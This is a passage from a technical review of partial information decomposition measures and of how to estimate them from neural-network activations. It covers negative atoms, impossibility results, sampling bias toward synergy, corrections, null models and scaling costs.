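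| Measure | Two-bit copy: redundant | Unique to each | Synergistic | Shared bit and XOR bit: redundant | Unique to each | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *I*<sub>min</sub> | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| MMI | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| BROJA | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *I*<sub>sx</sub> | 0.415 | 0.585 | 0.415 | 0.415 | 0.585 | 0.415 |

Only BROJA distinguishes the two networks. Each of the other three measures adds the fourth quantity missing from Shannon's theory but gives both networks the same decomposition.

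### Negative atoms

For the XOR of two binary neurons, *I*<sub>min</sub>, MMI and BROJA all give 1 bit of synergy and no redundant or unique information, whereas *I*<sub>sx</sub> gives a redundancy of −0.585 bits.

In *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) explain how this happens. Suppose both neurons are at 0, so the target is 0. The common knowledge is again that at least one neuron is at 0, which leaves three equally likely cases: (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0). The target is 0 only in the first. Knowing only this therefore lowers the probability of the true value from 1/2 to 1/3, so the common knowledge provides log₂(2/3) ≈ −0.585 bits of information about the target.

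Seeing one neuron in full brings the probability back to 1/2, so each neuron adds 0.585 bits of unique information to the common knowledge. The synergy is 0.415 bits, and the four parts add up to 1 bit.

Defenders of *I*<sub>sx</sub> interpret the negative value as misinformation. They split each atom into an informative and a misinformative component, neither of which is ever negative. In the XOR code, the common knowledge excludes one of four equally likely cases, so the informative component is log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits. The excluded case is also one of the two in which the target has its true value. Excluding it removes half the probability of that value, so the misinformative component is 1 bit. Subtracting this from the informative component gives −0.585 bits.

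This account of what the number means is coherent, but Matthias and colleagues, who include the measure's inventor, accept that the burden of proof is on anyone who proposes negative atoms. Some of the measure's results are awkward for anyone looking for distributed features. It gives each XOR neuron 0.585 bits of unique information about a target that is independent of that neuron. It also gives XOR 0.415 bits of synergy, the same as the two-bit copy, where nothing needs combining. The negative term also explains the table's last row. In the network with the shared bit, *A* contributes 1 bit of redundancy and *B* contributes −0.585 bits, and the sum, 0.415 bits, happens to match the two-bit copy.

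Negative atoms also occur in ordinary codes. For the two neurons that copy a bit with independent errors 10% of the time, *I*<sub>sx</sub> gives 0.59 bits of redundancy, which is more than the 0.53 bits of information either neuron carries about the bit. Each neuron's unique information is therefore about −0.06 bits.

### What no measure can achieve

It would be natural to look for a better formula, one that gives no redundancy in the two-bit copy and never goes negative. For two neurons, BROJA is such a formula. For three or more, none exists. Rauh and colleagues proved the original version of this result, and Matthias and colleagues showed that it needs weaker assumptions. No decomposition for three or more sources has all of these properties:

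- Non-negativity: no atom is negative.
- Invariance under relabelling: renaming the values of a neuron or of the target changes nothing.
- Independent identity: two independent neurons have no redundancy about a target that consists of their two values.

The proof uses three neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 hold independent fair bits, neuron 3 holds their XOR, and the target is the list of all three values. Each neuron carries 1 bit about the target, but the target has only 2 bits of entropy. Three separate bits would exceed that total, so if no atom is negative, at least two of the neurons must share some information about the target.

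Any two of the neurons are independent, and their values determine the remaining one. The target is therefore a relabelling of any such pair, so independent identity implies that no two neurons share information about the target, which is a contradiction.

Any two of the properties are compatible, so a definition has to give up only one. *I*<sub>min</sub> and MMI violate independent identity, Ince's measure violates non-negativity, and *I*<sub>sx</sub> violates both properties. Chicharro has argued for giving up invariance under relabelling, so that the redundancy may depend on what the target's values stand for. Rauh attributes the conflict to one bit of redundancy in the three-neuron code that no particular neurons share and for which the lattice has no atom.

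Mutual information obeys a chain rule: the information about a pair of things is the information about one of them plus the information about the other once the first is known. Matthias and colleagues also prove that, even for two neurons, no decomposition can combine a chain rule for redundancy with non-negativity and invariance under relabelling.

The counterexample has two neurons with independent fair bits. The target consists of neuron 1's bit and the XOR of both bits, and the redundancy is added up one part at a time. If neuron 1's bit comes first, its redundancy is 0 because neuron 2 carries no information about it. Once this bit is known, neuron 1 provides no further information about the XOR, so the total stays at 0. If the XOR comes first, its redundancy is 0 because neither neuron alone carries information about it. Once the XOR is known, each neuron's bit determines the other's,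 so both neurons reveal neuron 1's bit. This adds 1 bit of redundancy, which brings the total to 1 bit.

The proof uses relabelling only to swap the two components of the target. It uses non-negativity only to establish two conditions, that a neuron with no information about the target shares none with other neurons, and that two neurons that each determine the target share all the information about it. *I*<sub>sx</sub> obeys the chain rule but violates the first of these conditions, as its XOR value shows. Liardi and colleagues independently derived a conflict between the chain rule and Williams and Beer's original axioms.

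The chain rule matters when the target has several components, such as several properties of an image or a network's next state. If a measure lacks the chain rule, the redundancy about the whole target may not equal the sum of the redundancies found by working through the components one by one, and that sum can depend on the order.

Kolchinsky avoids these conflicts by dropping the equations that relate the parts to each other. For two sets, the size of the union is the sum of their sizes minus the size of the intersection. Kolchinsky sees no reason why information should follow this rule, and defines the union separately, as the least informative variable that is at least as useful as every neuron. Synergy is then the total information minus the union. This gives two kinds of unique information, one derived from the intersection and one from the union. Matthias and colleagues object that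 if redundant and unique information no longer add up to a neuron's mutual information, the parts should no longer be called by those names. Kolchinsky's framework may still suit a study that needs only a synergy value, but it doesn't provide the atoms on which representational complexity depends.

### Several measures on the same data

These disagreements would matter little if the measures agreed on realistic data, and several of them do agree in one important case. Barrett proved that *I*<sub>min</sub>, MMI, BROJA and the measure of Harder and colleagues coincide for Gaussian variables with a single target variable. The proof covers every nonnegative measure whose redundancy depends only on how each source by itself relates to the target. The four measures agree because they share this assumption, so their agreement doesn't show that the assumption is right.

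*I*<sub>dep</sub> does not share it and gives a different answer. For two Gaussian sources that are uncorrelated with each other and have correlations of 0.6 and 0.4 with the target, the four measures give 0.21 bits of synergy and *I*<sub>dep</sub> gives 0.12. The lowest synergy that keeps every term of the decomposition nonnegative is 0.08 bits. The Gaussian result is also of limited use for ReLU neurons, whose outputs are exactly zero for many inputs.

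In other cases, whether the definitions agree depends on the code. This table gives redundancy and synergy, in bits, for three more examples. In the three-value code, described in the previous section, each neuron is on for a different one of three target values. In the AND code, the target is 1 only if two independent binary neurons are both on.

| Code | *I*<sub>min</sub> | MMI | BROJA | *I*<sub>sx</sub> |
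|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three target values | 0.58 / 0.33 | 0.92 / 0.67 | 0.25 / 0 | 0.39 / 0.14 |
| AND | 0.31 / 0.50 | 0.31 / 0.50 | 0.31 / 0.50 | 0.12 / 0.31 |
| Two copies with independent noise | 0.53 / 0.21 | 0.53 / 0.21 | 0.53 / 0.21 | 0.59 / 0.27 |

*I*<sub>min</sub>, MMI and BROJA agree on the lower two codes, so testing only those codes would not distinguish them. On the three-value code, BROJA and MMI give values at opposite ends of the range that the equations allow.

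Van Santen and colleagues prove that part of this pattern holds in general for two sources. *I*<sub>dep</sub> never gives more redundancy than BROJA, BROJA never gives more than *I*<sub>min</sub>, and *I*<sub>min</sub> never gives more than MMI. Synergy follows the same order. MMI therefore gives the most synergy that any non-negative decomposition allows, which makes it a poor choice for a cautious claim that synergy exists.

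They also compared the measures on 800 random distributions, placing each result on a scale from 0 (the least redundancy that avoids negative parts) to 1 (MMI). BROJA's median position was 1.00 for binary variables but 0.63 for variables with three values, while *I*<sub>dep</sub>'s was between 0.13 and 0.23. The close match between BROJA and MMI on binary variables may disappear when a study divides activations into more levels. BROJA found both redundancy and synergy in at least 91% of the distributions, so we learn very little about a network just from finding synergy with BROJA. Measures that allow negative atoms produced at least one negative atom in 26% to 97% of cases, depending on the measure and the kind of distribution.

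Another of their simulations resembles a single artificial neuron. The target is a random bit whose probability of being 1 is a sigmoid (S-shaped) function of a weighted sum of two inputs, with no interaction term. MMI attributed more than 1% of the joint information to synergy in 86% of cases. In 46% of cases, it did so even though the inputs together carried no more information than the sum of what each carried separately. Across all cases, another non-negative measure could have eliminated 68% of the synergy found by MMI. With an interaction term, the figure was still 44%.

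When a study reports that several measures agree, some of that agreement may therefore be guaranteed mathematically. Van Santen and colleagues discuss a study of networks of psychiatric symptoms that found the same qualitative patterns with five measures. Whether redundancy or synergy dominates in a pair of sources depends only on mutual information terms, so the five measures had to agree on that. They could have disagreed about which pairs had the largest share of synergy, so their agreement there is informative.

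*Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) applies the measures to a constructed distribution in which, intuitively, each source has some unique information. *I*<sub>min</sub>, MMI, BROJA and the measure of Harder and colleagues give no unique information. Griffith and colleagues' common-variable measure and Ince's measure give unique information but no redundancy, and Finn and Lizier's measure gives negative redundancy. The first four results are not independent, because if BROJA gives neither source unique information, its redundancy equals MMI's, and the redundancy given by the other two measures always lies between those of BROJA and MMI.

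Liardi and colleagues recommend choosing a measure according to the problem, though their review does not test the measures on empirical data. They suggest first deciding what independent sources should provide. For example, if the target is the joint future state of two parts of a system, two parts that do not interact should have only unique information, which rules out *I*<sub>min</sub>, MMI and *I*<sub>sx</sub>. If the atoms are meant to represent amounts of information that someone can transmit or use, they should not be negative. If the data are noisy, small changes in the probabilities should not change the atoms abruptly, and some measures, including Ince's and Kolchinsky's, fail this test.

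This advice narrows the choice without settling it, and for more than two neurons it can leave nothing, because of the theorem on independent identity. Some conclusions, however, do not require a choice. For two sources and any non-negative measure, the synergy is at least

$$\max\bigl(0,\; I(S;R_1,R_2)-I(S;R_1)-I(S;R_2)\bigr),$$

and MMI gives the upper limit. The two limits coincide when one source carries no information about the target, as in XOR, or adds none to the other source. For the AND code they are 0.19 and 0.50 bits, so every non-negative measure finds some synergy there. For the two-bit copy they are 0 and 1 bit, and the whole of the reported synergy depends on the definition.

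## Estimating the parts from a trained network, and the bias towards synergy

The limits on synergy that hold for every non-negative measure assume exact probabilities. A researcher with a trained network has only activations recorded on a finite number of inputs, and must decide what to record before applying any formula.

### Sources, activity and targets

The sources and target are easy to choose in a small classifier. Ehrlich and colleagues treat every neuron in a layer as a source and the class label as the target, and a neuron's activation is already a single number. Larger units are harder to use as sources because their outputs are vectors. An attention head produces one for every token, and an expert (one of several alternative subnetworks, of which only a few process any given token) produces one for each token it processes. The researcher also has to decide whether an unselected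 expert's lack of output counts as zero or as a separate state. Most estimators cannot handle thousands of dimensions, so studies replace the vector with something smaller, such as its length or an average over tokens.

Replacing a unit's output with a summary can create synergy. Suppose unit 1 outputs two bits, a random bit *X* and the target bit *B*, while unit 2 outputs the XOR of those bits. Unit 1 alone determines the target, so there is no synergy. If the summary of unit 1 keeps only *X*, the target can be recovered only by combining the summary with unit 2's output, which gives 1 bit of synergy. A summary can also hide information completely. For example, a vector and its negative have the same length, so if the summary is the length, a head that encodes a binary property in the sign of its output appears to carry no information about that property.

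Two studies of models that answer questions about images show how many such decisions a large network requires. In *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026) use the average image-token embedding and the average text-token embedding as the two sources (an embedding is the vector that represents a token). In *How Vision Becomes Language*, Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026) average the activations at every layer, separately for the image tokens and the question tokens. An average ignores order, so if the vectors carry no information about position, "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" have the same average. Synergy between two such sources is synergy between image and text, and it does not show whether the representation of either is spread over many neurons.

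The choice of target matters just as much. With the correct label as the target, the decomposition covers only information relevant to the task. Xiu and colleagues instead use the model's own answer, so their results describe what drives the answer whether or not it is right. Either way, the researcher must choose the target in advance, which a sparse autoencoder doesn't require. For example, PID can show that a group of neurons encodes "this text is in French" only if somebody has labelled the texts by language.

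### Infinite or constant information

An ordinary trained network contains no randomness, and its activations are continuous numbers. Two different images almost never produce the same activations in a layer, so the activations identify the image. If the images come from a continuous distribution, the layer's mutual information with the input is infinite, because it takes infinitely many bits to specify a real number exactly. If there are 60,000 equally likely images, the mutual information is log₂ 60,000 ≈ 15.9 bits. The layer's information about the label equals the label's entropy, about 3.3 bits for ten equally common classes. These values are the same for every layer, and training does not change them.

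This was a serious problem for the well-known work of Tishby, Zaslavsky and Shwartz-Ziv, who described training as a path through the "information plane", whose axes are a layer's information about the input and about the label. To get finite numbers that changed during training, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby sorted the activations into bins. Ehrlich et al. cite Saxe et al. and Goldfeld et al. as showing that these numbers were not estimates of the network's mutual information. Two images become indistinguishable only if their activations fall into the same bins, so the curves at best measure how tightly the activations cluster relative to the bin width. With narrower bins, the values return to the constant.

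If each neuron also has a different activation for every image, any one neuron determines the label, so each carries all 3.3 bits, as does any pair. The PID equations then have only one non-negative solution, in which all the information is redundant and there is no synergy. This fixes the parts as well as the total, even in an untrained network. ReLU neurons are a partial exception because their output is exactly zero for many images, but their positive values still identify the remaining ones.

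Goldfeld and colleagues solved the problem by adding Gaussian noise to every activation, so that nearby values can't be told apart. This makes the information finite, but its value then depends on the amount of noise. An example in *Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions* (Ehrlich, Schick-Poland and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this matters. The target is the sum of two independent standard normal variables plus noise, much like a neuron that adds up two neurons in the previous layer. This table gives the information in bits for three noise levels, with MMI as the redundancy measure.

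| Standard deviation of the noise | Each source alone | Both sources | Synergy | Synergy as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 3.83 | 3.33 | 87% |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 7.14 | 6.64 | 93% |

Knowing one source leaves the other unknown, so the information it gives about the noisy sum levels off at half a bit as the noise shrinks. The two sources together determine the sum except for the noise, so their joint information grows without limit. A researcher can therefore get almost any amount of synergy from this addition by choosing the noise level.

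Ehrlich and colleagues avoid added noise by restricting each neuron to four or eight activation levels during training as well as analysis. Unlike binning applied only during analysis, this passes only the rounded values to the next layer, so the network cannot use the details that rounding removes. Mutual information is then well defined, and a later layer cannot contain more information about the label than an earlier one. The drawbacks are that the method needs a specially trained network and is harder to apply to activation functions such as ReLU, which has no upper limit to divide into levels. In their larger image classifier, they therefore quantised only the last layers, whose activations have a limited range.

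Researchers can rarely retrain an existing language model with eight levels per neuron. They can still legitimately bin its activations after training if they treat the bin numbers as new variables and make claims only about those. But synergy between bin numbers is not necessarily synergy between the activations that the next layer receives.

### Counting states

For discrete activations, the simplest estimator is the plug-in method, which counts how often each combination of target and source values occurs and uses these frequencies in place of the probabilities in the formulas. It assumes nothing about the form of the relation between neurons and target, so it can detect an XOR as easily as a copy. It works with every measure defined for discrete variables.

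For *I*<sub>min</sub>, MMI and *I*<sub>sx</sub>, the rest is arithmetic. BROJA requires a search for the least informative joint distribution. This is a convex optimisation problem, so a solver cannot get stuck in a false minimum, but it can be very large. The search has one variable for every combination of values, which is 640 for two eight-level neurons and ten classes, and more than ten billion if each source is a group of five such neurons.

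Continuous activations have to be binned before counting, and the result depends on the bins. In their simulations, Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026, *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*) use bins with equal numbers of samples. This is impossible for a ReLU neuron that outputs zero for 70% of inputs, because all those zeros must go into the same bin. Using more bins preserves more detail but leaves fewer samples for each combination of binned values, which is the main source of false synergy.

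### Gaussian formulas

If the sources and the target are jointly Gaussian, their covariances determine everything. Writing Σ for a covariance matrix,

$$I(S;R) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\det\Sigma_S\,\det\Sigma_R}{\det\Sigma_{SR}} .$$

MMI is the standard measure here because it requires no search and, by Barrett's theorem, gives the same values as BROJA for a single Gaussian target.

The theorem does not cover targets with several dimensions, where MMI can greatly overestimate both redundancy and synergy. *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition* (Venkatesh, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with a target made of two independent parts. Suppose source 1 records the first part three times as strongly as the second, source 2 does the opposite, and all recordings have independent noise of the same size as the weaker signal. Each source carries 2.16 bits. MMI compares only these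 totals, so it counts all 2.16 bits as redundant and reports 1.30 bits of synergy. But each part of the target is a single Gaussian number, for which MMI and BROJA agree. Decomposing the parts separately and adding the results gives 1 bit of redundancy, 1.16 bits unique to each source, and 0.14 bits of synergy.

Venkatesh and colleagues therefore compute BROJA itself, but search only Gaussian distributions. Only the covariances between the two sources can vary, so the number of free quantities grows with the square of the number of neurons instead of exponentially. Each step of the program adjusts these covariances to reduce the joint information, then moves to the nearest valid covariance matrix. In a test that repeatedly doubled a system by adding an independent copy, the parts correctly doubled each time, up to 128 dimensions per variable. Venkatesh and colleagues conjecture that when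 the data are Gaussian, the distribution that minimizes the joint information is too. If this is wrong, their estimates of redundancy and synergy are lower bounds.

The greater risk is that the data are not Gaussian. The XOR of two independent bits has no correlation with either bit, so the covariance matrix is the same as for three unrelated variables. A Gaussian estimator therefore gives zero information when the true answer is 1 bit of synergy. It can detect synergy that comes from averaging or cancelling noise, as when one neuron carries a signal plus a disturbance and another carries the disturbance alone. The Gaussian method of Venkatesh and colleagues came close to the exact values on simulated nerve-cell activity, but Lorenz and colleagues found that it gave extremely low information on two of three sets of real recordings. They recommend counting when the target is a discrete set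 of conditions, which includes class labels.

### Nearest neighbours, neural networks and flows

Nearest-neighbour methods need neither bins nor a Gaussian shape. To estimate mutual information from *N* samples, Kraskov and colleagues take each sample and find the distance to its *k*-th nearest neighbour, where neighbours must be close in both source and target. They then count how many samples lie within that distance in the source alone and in the target alone. If many samples are close in one but few are close in both, the variables are nearly independent. Ehrlich and colleagues adapt this to *I*<sub>sx</sub>, whose "or" statement means that a neighbour has to be close in the target and in at least one of the sources:

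$$\hat I_\cap^{\mathrm{sx}} = \psi(k) + \psi(N) - \bigl\langle \psi(n_{1\lor 2}) + \psi(n_S)\bigr\rangle .$$

ψ is the digamma function, which is close to a logarithm, and the angle brackets denote an average over the samples. *n*<sub>1∨2</sub> is the number of samples close in at least one source, and *n*<sub>*S*</sub> is the number close in the target. Using ψ gives a result in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Ehrlich and colleagues recommend a *k* of 2, 3 or 4, since larger values reduce the random error but blur fine detail.

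The estimator converges slowly when the variables have many dimensions or share a lot of information. "Close in at least one source" also depends on the units of measurement, so multiplying one neuron's activations by ten changes the redundancy even with infinitely many samples. This matters in a neural network because one can often multiply a neuron's output by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten without changing what the network computes. The paper suggests rescaling variables that measure similar things on different scales.

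The continuous measure can also be misleading. In one test, the target is a copy of source 1 with a little noise, and source 2 is irrelevant. Of the 6.64 bits of information about the target, the measure assigns 5.53 to synergy, and it assigns −5.53 bits of unique information to source 2 to balance the equations. A search for distributed features using this measure would find a large one in a pair of neurons where only one carries information about the target.

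Neural estimators replace the table of probabilities with a trained network. Xiu and colleagues use BATCH, which Liang and colleagues developed to approximate BROJA for long vectors and a target with few possible values. The network represents a candidate joint distribution, and training on small batches of data lowers that distribution's joint information. The Sinkhorn algorithm keeps each source's relation to the target fixed by rescaling the rows and columns of a table in turn until they have the required sums. The estimator needs separate data for training and evaluation. On a set of medical questions, Xiu and colleagues had 1,500 examples for training and 500 for evaluation. It is difficult to bound how much errors in training affect the result.

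BATCH also needs the model's answers given one source alone. Xiu and colleagues obtain these by replacing the embeddings of the other source with random noise of the same mean and spread. When the model then gives little probability to any of the answer options, they treat it as having no preference. The PID equations assume that the answers from one source and from both fit a single joint distribution. They may not, because a model's response to noise is not the same as its average response over real images.

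Wu and colleagues use another method, PID Flow. They reduce the averaged activations with principal component analysis, then apply a normalising flow, which is an invertible network trained to make its output Gaussian. They then use a Gaussian formula. The flow preserves mutual information because it transforms each variable invertibly, but averaging and principal component analysis are not invertible and can lose information. Variables that are each Gaussian also need not be jointly Gaussian, so the formula can miss an XOR-like relation that remains after the transformation. Wu and colleagues describe the result as a proxy for comparing layers and do not claim to recover the exact decomposition.

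### Synergy from pure noise

All these methods work from a finite number of samples, which biases their estimates. The bias is easiest to understand when the estimates come from counting. If a binary neuron is independent of a binary label and we record only two images, both the labels and the activations differ a quarter of the time. The neuron then seems to predict the label perfectly, with 1 bit of information. Otherwise the estimate is 0, so the average is 0.25 bits instead of the true value of zero. Estimated mutual information is never negative, so chance fluctuations cannot cancel out when the true value is zero.

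For larger samples, the bias is approximately

$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{(|S|-1)(|R|-1)}{2N\ln 2}\ \text{bits},$$

where |*S*| is the number of target values, |*R*| is the number of source states and *N* is the number of samples. Consider two eight-level neurons that respond at random, and ten classes. A single neuron has 8 states and the pair has 64, so the bias for the pair is nine times as large, and MMI counts the excess as synergy. The formula gives these values in bits, all of which should be zero:

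| Samples | Each neuron alone | Both neurons | Synergy with MMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.045 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.041 | 0.036 |
| 60,000 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.006 |

With 1,000 samples, two neurons that carry no information about the classes look like a clear case of a distributed feature. The formula underestimates the bias, because it gives only the leading term and there are fewer than two samples for each of the 640 combinations. A fuller calculation, with equally likely levels and classes, gives a bias of about 0.48 bits for the pair.

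A different redundancy measure would not help much. The difference between synergy and redundancy is the same under every definition, as Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025) stress in *Shannon invariants*, so its bias is too. By the leading-order formula, the estimated information in the two neurons together is 0.32 bits more than the sum of their individual estimates, so every non-negative measure would give between 0.32 and 0.36 bits of synergy.

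Lorenz and colleagues studied this bias systematically for BROJA, *I*<sub>min</sub> and MMI. The bias in synergy grows in proportion to |*S*|*R*²/*N*, where *R* is now the number of levels per source, while the bias in redundancy grows at most in proportion to |*S*|*R*/*N*. Synergy is more biased because it depends on the full table of both sources and the target, whereas redundancy in these measures depends only on the smaller tables for one source and the target. For BROJA this is partly a conjecture, which they confirmed in simulations. The Gaussian version has the same imbalance, which grows with the variables' dimension.

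The bias is large in real recordings. Lorenz and colleagues reanalysed three sets of nerve-cell data from mice and a monkey. Correcting for the bias barely changed redundancy, but uncorrected synergy exceeded the corrected value by about 60%, 200% and 800%. In two of the three sets, synergy wrongly appeared larger than redundancy before correction. The uncorrected method also gave substantial synergy for brain activity recorded before a stimulus appeared, which cannot contain information about the stimulus.

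They derive from their simulations the rule of thumb that corrected estimates are reliable if *N* is greater than 4|*S*|*R*². Two eight-level neurons and ten classes therefore require 2,560 samples, which are easy to collect from an artificial network. If the target is the next token, with a vocabulary of 50,000, the requirement rises to 12.8 million. The bias also gets worse with more sources, and for the synergy among three it grows with *R*³. Activations from the same passage of text are not independent, so a million tokens provide less information than a million independent samples.

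### The training set as the whole population

For five eight-level neurons, even 60,000 images are too few by this standard. There are 32,768 possible patterns, and the leading-order formula gives a bias of 3.5 bits for pure noise, which is more than the entropy of ten classes. A trained network uses far fewer patterns, so the actual bias would be smaller, but still too large to ignore.

Ehrlich and colleagues analysed layers of this kind and avoided the problem by treating the training set as the entire population. The frequencies in the training set are then the true probabilities, so there is no sampling error. They justify this choice by arguing that the training images drive the learning process, so the decomposition shows the kind of representation that training produces. A test set, by contrast, is a sample from a potentially unlimited supply of images, and they note that estimates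 from it may be biased.

This choice is legitimate, but it changes what the numbers mean. If the 1,000 images in the noise example are the whole population, the roughly 0.4 bits are no longer an error. Learning the state of both neurons does reduce uncertainty about the label of an image drawn at random from this set, because the accidental associations are facts about the set. The decomposition then measures how the activations separate the labels of these particular images, and it cannot distinguish a general rule from a coincidence.

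The population view is not enough to establish a feature, which is usually expected to be present in new inputs too. It also makes training and test data harder to compare, because the training value is exact while the test value is an estimate biased towards synergy. For a language model, this view is hardly practical, because the training text is too large to analyse in full and any part selected from it is again a sample.

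### Corrections

The oldest remedy is to calculate the bias and subtract it. *Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures* (Panzeri and Treves, 1996) derives the leading terms of the bias in mutual information and shows how to estimate them from the data. With MMI, one can correct each mutual information separately. No exact formula exists for BROJA, because sampling errors also affect the minimization.

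Shuffling estimates the bias without a formula. One assigns the labels to the samples at random, which destroys any real relation between them, and repeats the whole decomposition, so any synergy that remains is due to bias. Lorenz and colleagues average this synergy over 20 shuffles and subtract it from the original result. In the noise example this would remove almost all of the false synergy. When the neurons do carry information, it usually removes too much, because informative neurons respond to each class with fewer patterns and so have a smaller bias than the shuffled data. The method is therefore conservative, and synergy that remains after the subtraction is unlikely to be an artefact of the sample size.

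Another method recomputes the parts on halves and quarters of the data, fits a curve in 1/*N* and extends it to an infinite sample. The resulting estimate of synergy still tends to be slightly too high, so Lorenz and colleagues combine this method with shuffling, using weights tuned on simulated data. With 512 samples, the combination was accurate for up to six levels per neuron, compared with two for uncorrected counting. For plain mutual information, *Correcting for the sampling bias problem in spike train information measures* (Panzeri, Senatore and colleagues, 2007) had already recommended a combination of two methods. The paper found this combination unbiased with as few samples per stimulus as there are possible responses. The example with two neurons and ten classes would then need 640 samples, a quarter of what the rule for PID requires.

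Gaussian estimates need their own correction. The bias of Gaussian mutual information has an exact formula that depends only on the number of samples and dimensions, but it does not determine how to divide the bias among the parts. Venkatesh and colleagues assume that the union information (everything except synergy) is inflated by the same percentage as the total. This assumption worked in their examples with ten dimensions per variable, though they call it a heuristic.

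Lorenz and colleagues found that the assumption fails. The union information is much less biased than the total, so the correction removes too much from it, which makes both synergy and redundancy too high. In their simulations, the remaining error reached 30% to 40% of the true total, even in large samples. They instead draw new samples of the same size from the estimated Gaussian distribution, measure how much the parts increase, and average this correction with the one from shuffling. As a rule of thumb, they recommend more than 12 samples per dimension when each source and the target have the same number of dimensions. Activation vectors with 4,096 entries would require about 49,000 samples, which helps to explain why studies of large models reduce the number of dimensions first.

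These corrections are heuristic too, and Lorenz and colleagues did not test them on *I*<sub>sx</sub> or on neural estimators. It is easier to collect more samples from an artificial network than from a brain, so researchers can check whether the synergy keeps shrinking as the sample grows. They can just as easily shuffle the labels, which works for any estimator, including those with no known bias formula.

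### Null models

Even exact values can be hard to compare, because the proportions of the parts change with the total amount of information. Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems*, show this with a target that is the average of two correlated Gaussian sources plus noise. They vary only the noise. With MMI, synergy falls from 56% of the information at the lowest noise level in their example to 26% when the noise variance is a hundred times as large, so the system goes from mostly synergistic to mostly redundant. Dividing each part by the total, which is the usual way to compare systems, does not help, since these figures are already percentages.

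The pattern holds for Gaussian systems in general. Liardi and colleagues generated 10,000 random systems with 1 nat of total mutual information and another 10,000 with 3 nats. Unique information dominated most of the systems with 1 nat, and synergy dominated at 3 nats. A layer usually gains information about the label during training, so a rising share of synergy might only reflect the rising total.

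Their solution is to compare a system with random systems that have the same total mutual information. The procedure generates a random relation between sources and target, adjusts the noise until the mutual information matches, and decomposes the result. Repeating this many times gives the rank of the real system's synergy among the random ones. A rank of 0.95 means that the real system has more synergy than 95% of the random systems. They checked that the ranks identified the right type in three artificial systems that were clearly redundant, unique or synergistic, across a hundredfold range of noise.

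The rank depends on which random systems one considers typical. Liardi and colleagues draw random coefficients and covariances for the Gaussian case and give a separate version for discrete variables, but neither closely resembles a trained network. The procedure also matches the estimated total, which is too high in small samples, so a researcher has to correct that estimate before using it.

Shuffling only the relation of interest can also provide a null model. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, 2026) uses a language model's probabilities to measure how much two premises in a student essay help to predict the claim they support. The average redundancy was 0.63 bits per token, but random combinations of premises and claims still gave 0.12 bits. The sources here are texts, but the same comparison works for neurons, with the synergy between randomly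 chosen neurons from the same layer as the baseline. Comparing a pair with this baseline shows whether its synergy is unusual or whether the estimator finds about the same amount everywhere.

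## How the cost grows with the number of neurons

Most of the estimators described so far handle two sources, which give only four atoms. A layer of a real network has hundreds or thousands of neurons, and the number of atoms grows much faster than exponentially with the number of sources. Van Santen and colleagues list the number of atoms and of mutual informations for up to six sources. This table extends their list to seven sources and adds the number of joint states for neurons with eight activation levels.

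| Neurons | Atoms | Mutual informations | Joint states of eight-level neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 64 |
| 3 | 18 | 7 | 512 |
| 4 | 166 | 15 | 4,096 |
| 5 | 7,579 | 31 | 32,768 |
| 6 | 7,828,352 | 63 | 262,144 |
| 7 | about 2.4 trillion | 127 | 2,097,152 |

The atom counts are the Dedekind numbers minus two. A Dedekind number counts the yes-or-no patterns that define the atoms, plus two patterns that PID excludes: one with no yes, and one with a yes even for the empty group.

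The number of atoms grows so fast because groups of equal size never contain one another, so any nonempty selection of them labels an atom. Six neurons have 20 groups of three, and these groups alone give 2²⁰ − 1 atoms, or more than a million. Ten neurons have 252 groups of five, giving more than 10⁷⁵ atoms. According to *A Mereological Approach to Higher-Order Structure in Complex Systems* (2024), mathematicians know the Dedekind numbers only up to the ninth.

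Ehrlich and colleagues argue that this is not a shortcoming of PID, because information can be spread over several neurons in that many ways. But the atoms of a particular network can't all vary freely. For example, with six eight-level neurons and ten classes, the 7.8 million atoms are calculated from only 2.6 million joint probabilities. *Introducing a differentiable measure of pointwise shared information* (2020), the paper that proposed *I*<sub>sx</sub>, discusses this dependence between atoms.

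### Atoms, redundancies and samples

The number of atoms in a PID, the time to compute each redundancy, and the number of samples needed grow at different rates with the number of neurons. People often combine all three when they say that PID "doesn't scale".

Every atom needs its own redundancy, and the time this takes to compute depends on the measure. With MMI, each redundancy is the smallest of several mutual informations, and five neurons have just 31 of these. With *I*<sub>sx</sub>, the time for one redundancy on one occasion is proportional to the number of joint states of the neurons and the target. Adding a sixth eight-level neuron therefore makes each redundancy take eight times as long to compute, and there are about a thousand times as many redundancies. If the redundancies take a minute for five neurons, they take nearly six days for six neurons and about 39,000 years for seven.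 The calculations for different atoms and occasions are independent, so they are easy to split among processors, but this only reduces the time by a constant factor.

The number of samples needed depends on the number of joint states, and it would be a problem even if there were only one atom to compute. Five neurons with eight levels each and ten classes have 327,680 joint states. The previous section's rule of thumb for two neurons amounts to four samples per joint state. If it also held for larger groups, five neurons would need 1.3 million samples and six would need 10.5 million. Gaussian formulas avoid this sampling problem but don't change the number of atoms.

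Five sources has been the practical limit because the first two costs rise sharply at six. Ehrlich and colleagues built a handwritten-digit recognition network with three successive layers of only five neurons each, so that they could decompose each layer in full. Riedl and Rosas call the full decomposition intractable for six or more variables.

### The fast Möbius transform

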